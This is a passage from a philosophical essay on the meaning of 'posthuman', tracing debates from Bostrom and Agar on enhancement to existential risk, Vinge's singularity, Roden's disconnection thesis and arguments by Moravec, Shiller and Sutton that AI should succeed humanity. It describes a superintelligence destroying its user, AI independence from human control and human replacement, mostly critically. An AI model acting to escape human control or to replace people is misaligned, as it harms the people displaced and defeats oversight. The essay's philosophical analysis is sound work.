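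This is an effective reply to a blanket objection from identity, but it does less to show that becoming posthuman is good. Agar points out that most children want and expect to grow up, so it makes sense to judge their choices by what their adult selves will think. Adults who expect no radical enhancement have no such reason to defer to a posthuman self who would find their marriage or their love of Jane Austen worthless.

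Bostrom adds that if people usually matured into posthumans, we would see failing to do so as a misfortune. That may be true, but people do not usually mature into posthumans, and the remark suggests that what we consider a misfortune depends partly on what is normal. Hauskeller goes further and accuses Bostrom of tacitly assuming that humans have a natural goal, as though we were acorns and posthumans were oaks. This is unfair to the 2008 essay, in which Bostrom denies that anything is good because it is part of human nature, although the title, "Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up", does encourage Hauskeller's reading.

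Gradual change may help. Agar thinks it makes no difference in principle, since dementia is no more welcome when it arrives slowly. In *Weak transhumanism*, Brennan (2023) proposes moderate enhancements spread over generations, so that nobody changes radically from her own baseline. Doctors would have to make some of the changes before birth or in early childhood. This proposal answers much of Agar's worry, though the beneficiaries would be our descendants. It therefore supports the claim that posthuman lives could be good, but not the claim that most people now alive could benefit from becoming posthuman.

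### Commitments and human nature

A person might also have made promises that she could not keep as a posthuman. Suppose Mr Bloggs is devoted to his wife, and one of her central wishes is that he not become posthuman. Bostrom agrees that the change might then be bad for him overall, but calls this a special case, since most of our projects would go better with more time and ability.

That is true of writing a history of Portugal, but less obviously true of friendships, whose value can depend on two people finding the same things difficult or funny. Bostrom answers that someone who has learned to love Schoenberg can still enjoy folk songs. This makes loss avoidable, which is enough for his claim that becoming posthuman could be good. Agar may still be right that enthusiasts underestimate how often such loss would happen.

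Another objection is that each kind of thing flourishes in its own way, so becoming posthuman might do a human no more good than becoming a rhododendron would do a clover. Bostrom replies that people, unlike plants, have interests that depend on what they care about. A human has reason to sleep, but that gives her no reason to avoid becoming someone who doesn't need to. And if our natural purpose is to exercise reason, according to a tradition going back to Aristotle, greater intelligence would serve that purpose better.

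### Dignity

Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama, the best-known conservative critics of enhancement, object to it on grounds of human dignity. Kass thinks our given nature deserves special respect, and that trying to turn a man into more than a man might dehumanise him, as turning him into a cockroach would. Fukuyama locates human dignity in what he calls Factor X. In a passage Vaccari quotes, he describes it as an essential quality that has lasted through every change in human history and supports our sense of ourselves. He fears that biotechnology could disturb Factor X and, with it, the basis of equal rights.

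Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, distinguishes the fear that being posthuman might itself be degrading from the fear that posthumans might threaten ordinary humans. Against Kass, he argues that what nature gives us is sometimes harmful. Malaria and dementia are natural, and so is much human cruelty, so we need some other standard to decide which parts of our nature to keep. This defeats a general appeal to nature. Kass could still make the narrower claim that particular human goods depend on human limits, but that is Agar's argument, and Kass would have to name the goods.

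In response to Fukuyama's worry, Bostrom proposes a concept of dignity broad enough to include posthumans. He writes, as quoted in First Things, that dignity depends on what we are and "have the potential to become", and that ancestry has no bearing on it. He adds that we might already look posthuman to a hunter-gatherer. If equal status depends on the ability to reason and act morally, enhancement need not take it from anyone, including people who remain unenhanced.

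Posthumans might not respect that status. Agar says that a piece of paper with your name on it ought to be enough to mark a pile of money on a street corner as yours, but you would still be wise to use a bank. He worries that posthumans would treat weaker beings as powerful people always have. Bostrom puts such conflict at level 2 and leaves it out of the 2008 essay, so a reader could accept every argument in the essay and still vote to ban the first treatment.

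## What does the word do in debates about the long-term future and AI?

In his 2008 essay, Bostrom applies "posthuman" to individuals. When he writes about the long-term future, he mostly applies it to whole societies, and sometimes only to their level of technology. A society can be posthuman in that sense without containing any posthuman people. This matters for debates about AI because an advanced civilisation might contain no people.

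### Posthumanity as something we could lose

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorts such disasters into four groups:

- **Bangs:** intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly, through an accident or a deliberate act.
- **Crunches:** human life continues, but humanity permanently loses the chance to develop into posthumanity.
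- **Shrieks:** some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is an extremely narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
- **Whimpers:** a posthuman civilisation arises, and the things we value then slowly and irrevocably disappear from it, or almost disappear.

Three of these definitions rely on posthumanity, and the crunch relies on it most. If people lived in peace and comfort for a million years under a world government that never let them enhance themselves, Bostrom would call it an existential disaster. He gives *Brave New World* as an example. Someone who thinks ordinary human lives are good enough has little reason to agree. To persuade them, Bostrom needs to show that some posthuman lives would be very good, as he argues in the 2008 essay, and probably also that they would be much better than ours.

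Bostrom considers a view on which even a delay in becoming posthuman could be a disaster. If a good posthuman future must include as many as possible of the people now alive, a smooth transition eighty years from now would come too late for nearly all of them, unless life extension or cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) saved them. He says this raises a profound problem about value, which he leaves unresolved.

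He also does not settle who belongs to posthumanity. In one footnote, he defines it as a society of highly enhanced beings "that we might one day be able to become". In another, he implies that a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond any human's, could count as "some form of posthumanity", even though no human would have become it.

The uncertainty affects how Bostrom classifies an AI catastrophe. He lists a badly programmed superintelligence under both bangs and shrieks. In his example of a bang, someone gives the machine a mathematical problem and it turns the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. But a bang requires Earth-originating intelligent life to go extinct, and the machine is intelligent and comes from Earth, so the example fits the definition only if the machine doesn't count as alive.

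### From enhanced people to advanced technology

Bostrom's simulation argument, published in 2003, is about whether we are living in a computer simulation. The first of its three alternatives is that humanity will very probably go extinct before reaching a "posthuman stage", when it would have most of the technological capabilities that we can already show to be physically possible. The argument depends on civilisations having enormous computing power, whether or not their citizens are enhanced.

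Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, describes four families of futures: extinction, recurrent collapse, a plateau and posthumanity. He defines a "posthuman condition" as one with at least one of these features:

- a population of more than one trillion persons
- a life expectancy of more than 500 years
- a large share of people whose cognitive abilities exceed today's human maximum by more than two standard deviations
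- most people being able, most of the time, to decide almost everything they see, hear and feel
- human psychological suffering becoming rare
- any other change as large or as profound as one of these

He admits that the list is vague and arbitrary, and points out that it does not require anyone to modify human nature directly.

One feature is enough, so a civilisation of a trillion ordinary people would be in a posthuman condition. If they lived in space colonies, died at eighty and were no cleverer than we are, none of them would be posthuman by the 2008 definition. Similarly, a nation whose people lived to 600 but were bedridden from the age of 100 would meet the 500-year lifespan threshold without anyone having a posthuman healthspan. The Struldbrugs in *Gulliver's Travels*, who live forever but keep ageing, are a fictional example of long life without lasting health.

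The two papers can also classify the same regime differently. In 2002, a world government that used surveillance or mind control to stop technological progress counted as a crunch, because it would keep humanity from becoming posthuman. In 2009, Bostrom suggested that such powerful means of control might change human life so much that the result would itself count as posthuman.

### Technological maturity

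*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) revises the classification and replaces posthumanity in the definitions with technological maturity, which Bostrom defines as capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. The four classes of disaster become human extinction before maturity, permanent stagnation below it, a "flawed realization" of it, and ruin after a good start at maturity.

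This removes the requirement that anybody become posthuman, because a mature civilisation must be able to enhance its members but does not have to do so. People who could easily live for a thousand years and chose not to would not have stagnated, so anyone who considers their choice a catastrophe has to argue that they wasted most of the value they could have realised. That is clearer than the 2002 scheme, in which their choice could seem to count as a crunch by definition.

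The older ideal still appears elsewhere in the paper. Bostrom writes that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology might be an existential catastrophe. His largest estimates of what is at stake also depend on a radical change in what people are made of. He gives a lower bound of 10<sup>34</sup> life-years if biological humans spread across the reachable universe, but 10<sup>54</sup>, a hundred billion billion times as many, if future minds run mainly on computers. The minds in the second estimate are emulations of human brains, so they need not be individually posthuman, though a trillion of them would meet the 2009 population threshold.

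Bostrom redefines "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life, with "intelligent" meaning capable of language, science, technology and cumulative culture. He does so because he thinks the boundaries of a biological species are unlikely to match what we have reason to value. Under this definition, a civilisation of machines could count as humanity. If every human being were dead and those machines lacked consciousness, the outcome would be classed as a "flawed realisation" rather than human extinction.

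That outcome still counts as a catastrophe under the classification, so the change need not make anyone less worried about it. But readers who see a promise to prevent "human extinction" will probably assume the promise is about people like themselves.

### Vinge and the post-human era

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had already used the word more ominously. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Such an intelligence could design still better ones, each faster than the last, until human affairs as we know them ended and what he called the "Post-Human era" began.

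Vinge describes four routes to a post-human era. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might merge closely with computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. Only the last two clearly make people more than human. With the first two, the era could be post-human simply because humans no longer run it, which is close to the meaning that Humanity+'s FAQ warns against.

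Vinge considered physical extinction possible, but thought there might be worse outcomes. Minds of roughly human ability would still be useful in a post-human world, perhaps as components of larger ones. Some might do nothing but process signals. Others might seem very human, except for a devotion to their task that we would now treat as mental illness. Vinge wrote that these minds might be the closest thing left to what we call human.

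Vernor Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. His question casts doubt on whether speed alone would make a mind posthuman, as in Humanity+'s example of an uploaded mind running a thousand times faster, though such a mind could presumably use some of its extra time to work out how to improve itself.

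### Is a brilliant AI system already posthuman?

Present AI systems have proved theorems that the best human mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The FAQ allows wholly synthetic posthumans, which raises the question of whether any of these systems is already posthuman. Bostrom wrote his 2008 definition mainly with enhanced people in mind, so applying it to AI systems is an extrapolation.

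The capacity part of the definition looks fairly easy for an AI system to meet, since one posthuman capacity is enough and Bostrom counts memory and deductive reasoning as part of cognition. He also includes understanding and appreciating mathematics. A system may prove a theorem without appreciating it, but memory and deductive reasoning don't require appreciation.

A posthuman also need not have started out as human, since Bostrom's list of objections mentions attempts "to create new posthuman beings" as well as attempts to transform humans.

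The definition also depends on what counts as a "being". If any object counts, a pocket calculator could be posthuman, since it multiplies faster than anyone alive. Requiring a broad intellectual capacity would exclude the calculator, but a general-purpose AI system might still qualify. The better reason for caution about calling such a system posthuman is that Bostrom's two theses are about lives that go well or badly *for the one living them*, so being a posthuman in his sense can be good only if there is someone for whom it is good.

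Whether this excludes present AI depends partly on one's theory of well-being. If well-being consists only of pleasant or worthwhile experience, an unconscious system has none. Bostrom does not commit to that theory. If well-being is getting what one wants, an unconscious system might qualify, provided it can have real desires.

A present AI system may technically meet the definition of "posthuman", but its mathematical ability doesn't support either of Bostrom's theses. It doesn't show that the system has a good life, and it certainly doesn't show that becoming posthuman would be good for us, since nobody became the system. Calling the system "posthuman" encourages people to apply Bostrom's conclusions to it without his reasons.

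### Roden's alternative

In *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis* (2011), the philosopher David Roden sets out the view that "wide descendants" of current humans could stop being human through a history of technical alteration. Wide descent can be cultural or technological as well as biological, so a robot could count as our descendant. Roden's definition of posthumans does not mention superior capacities. He uses "alteration" because it is neutral about value, whereas "enhancement" implies improvement.

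According to a review of Roden's book *Posthuman Life*, transhumanists make an ethical claim about enhancement, while Roden's speculative posthumanism makes only the metaphysical claim that posthumans could exist.

According to *Disconnection at the Limit* (Roden, 2018), a descendant of humans becomes posthuman when it becomes an independent agent, withdrawing from human social systems through a technological "disconnection". A robot remains a "wide human", part of the larger human system, as long as it needs its human-related functions to exist.

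By this definition, the AI mathematician no longer counts as posthuman. It runs in data centres that people build and power because they want its answers, so it is still wide human, however good its proofs are. But a colony of rather stupid robots that mined their own metal, built their own replacements and no longer needed us could be posthuman. The eight-hundred-year-old woman would stay wide human if she kept her job and her friends.

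Roden's account is more useful to someone worried about losing control of AI, because it defines posthumans by their independence, which matters for control whether or not the machine is cleverer than we are. But independence comes in degrees. An AI system could take no orders from humans and rent its own servers with money it earns selling software, yet it would shut down without human customers. Roden's definition is also neutral about value, so we cannot use it to decide whether to hope for posthumans or prevent them.

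### Descendants or replacements?

Some writers would welcome AI systems that replaced humans as the main shapers of the future. Hans Moravec regarded intelligent robots as the children of our minds. In *Robot* (1999), he argued that we should give them every advantage and bow out when we can no longer contribute. He saw this as inheritance, because the machines would receive our culture and knowledge, though not our genes.

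The philosopher Derek Shiller argues in "In Defense of Artificial Replacement" (2017) that we should engineer our own extinction, assuming we will be able to create artificial creatures with whatever physical and mental traits we choose. We could give these creatures better lives than humans have, and the planet's resources would support more of those lives if humans were not using them. His argument rests on the principle that we have strong reason to give future generations a much better world if we would sacrifice comparatively little to do so.

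The harm to us could be small only if nobody were killed, for example if people just stopped having children. Even then, many people would find being a childless last generation a great loss. The argument also leaves out the second thesis of Bostrom's essay, that becoming posthuman could be good *for us*. Shiller's successors might have wonderful posthuman lives, but no human would get to live one, so people who hope to become posthuman themselves have no selfish reason to support him.

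Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which AI systems learn from reward), relies more on inevitability. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that humanity has no unified view or government that could decide the matter, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession to AI or to AI-augmented humans is inevitable, and encouraged people to consider seeing the new intelligences as offspring to be proud of.

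Sutton's conclusion covers two very different futures, because in one of them the successors are augmented people. His argument also shows at most what will happen, not whether it would be good. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, has a good reply to anyone who infers that the winners deserve to win: if a plague killed all mammals, its greater fitness would not make that outcome good.

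### Bostrom's conditions

Bostrom thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon, so he does not object to machine successors as such. But he fears that competition would produce successors that are not conscious, and he describes how this could happen without anyone intending it.

Bostrom describes a future in which people upload themselves and the uploads can make copies. An upload that needs arithmetic buys time on a specialised arithmetic module, then hires a language module to express its thoughts, and eventually an executive module to make its personal decisions. Uploads that insist on doing everything themselves lose out to more efficient rivals. The result may be a rich and highly intelligent economy made of parts that are no more conscious than a company is. Bostrom calls such a society, in a sense, "uninhabited".

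In his second scenario, the workers stay conscious but have no time for music, friendship or jokes, because any upload that takes an evening off falls behind those that keep working. Since uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, their population could grow faster than the economy and push average income down to subsistence.

Bostrom does not claim that either future is likely. He argues that if one of them is the default, only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could prevent it. A singleton might tax outsourcing and subsidise beings who live worthwhile lives. A country that tried this alone would fall behind its competitors. Sutton's first premise is that humanity has no unified view, and Bostrom thinks we may need to change that political condition. But a singleton is dangerous too, since a repressive world government was one of the "shrieks"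 in Bostrom's 2002 paper.

These scenarios are a serious problem for Shiller, who assumes that we could choose our successors' traits. Even if we chose well at the start, competition could eliminate those traits. We might also be wrong about which machines are conscious. Bostrom's 2013 paper suggests another reason to delay replacing ourselves. If we are deeply uncertain about what is valuable, we should keep our ability to find out and change course. Humans who coexist with happy machines can still decide to leave the planet to them later, but they could not reverse that decision once they were extinct.

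### Torres's objection

The philosopher Émile Torres objects to the transhumanist ideal itself. In *Human Extinction* (2023), Torres distinguishes between *Homo sapiens* dying out and *Homo sapiens* dying out *without successors*. People who care only about avoiding the second could accept our species dying out, provided that suitable posthumans replaced it. Torres argues that many transhumanists and longtermists (people who give great moral weight to the far future) hold roughly this position, and that their talk of preventing human extinction conceals it.

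Torres seems right about what the definitions allow. Under Bostrom's 2013 definition, "humanity" could survive the death of every human being. The word "conceals" is less fair to Bostrom, who states the definition openly and gives a reason for it. His reason is a decent one in some cases. If our descendants changed themselves over ten thousand years until they could no longer interbreed with us, *Homo sapiens* would be gone, but it is hard to see who would have been harmed.

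AI successors are a harder case because the change could happen within a lifetime and against people's wishes. If machines pushed aside eight billion people, the fact that they were our cultural descendants would not make it acceptable. It would wrong those people even if the machines then had excellent lives. Torres's objection is strongest in this case and much weaker against a person who wants to cure her own ageing.

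Commentators sometimes confuse humans becoming posthuman with AI replacing humans. In June 2025, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated long enough for Douthat to remark on it, then said yes. Many people took the pause as a sign that he was unsure whether humans should survive. But Thiel went on to describe transhumanism as a radical transformation of the human body into an immortal one, and complained that existing ideas of transformation were not ambitious enough. He wanted people to become posthuman, which is poor evidence that he wants AI to replace them.
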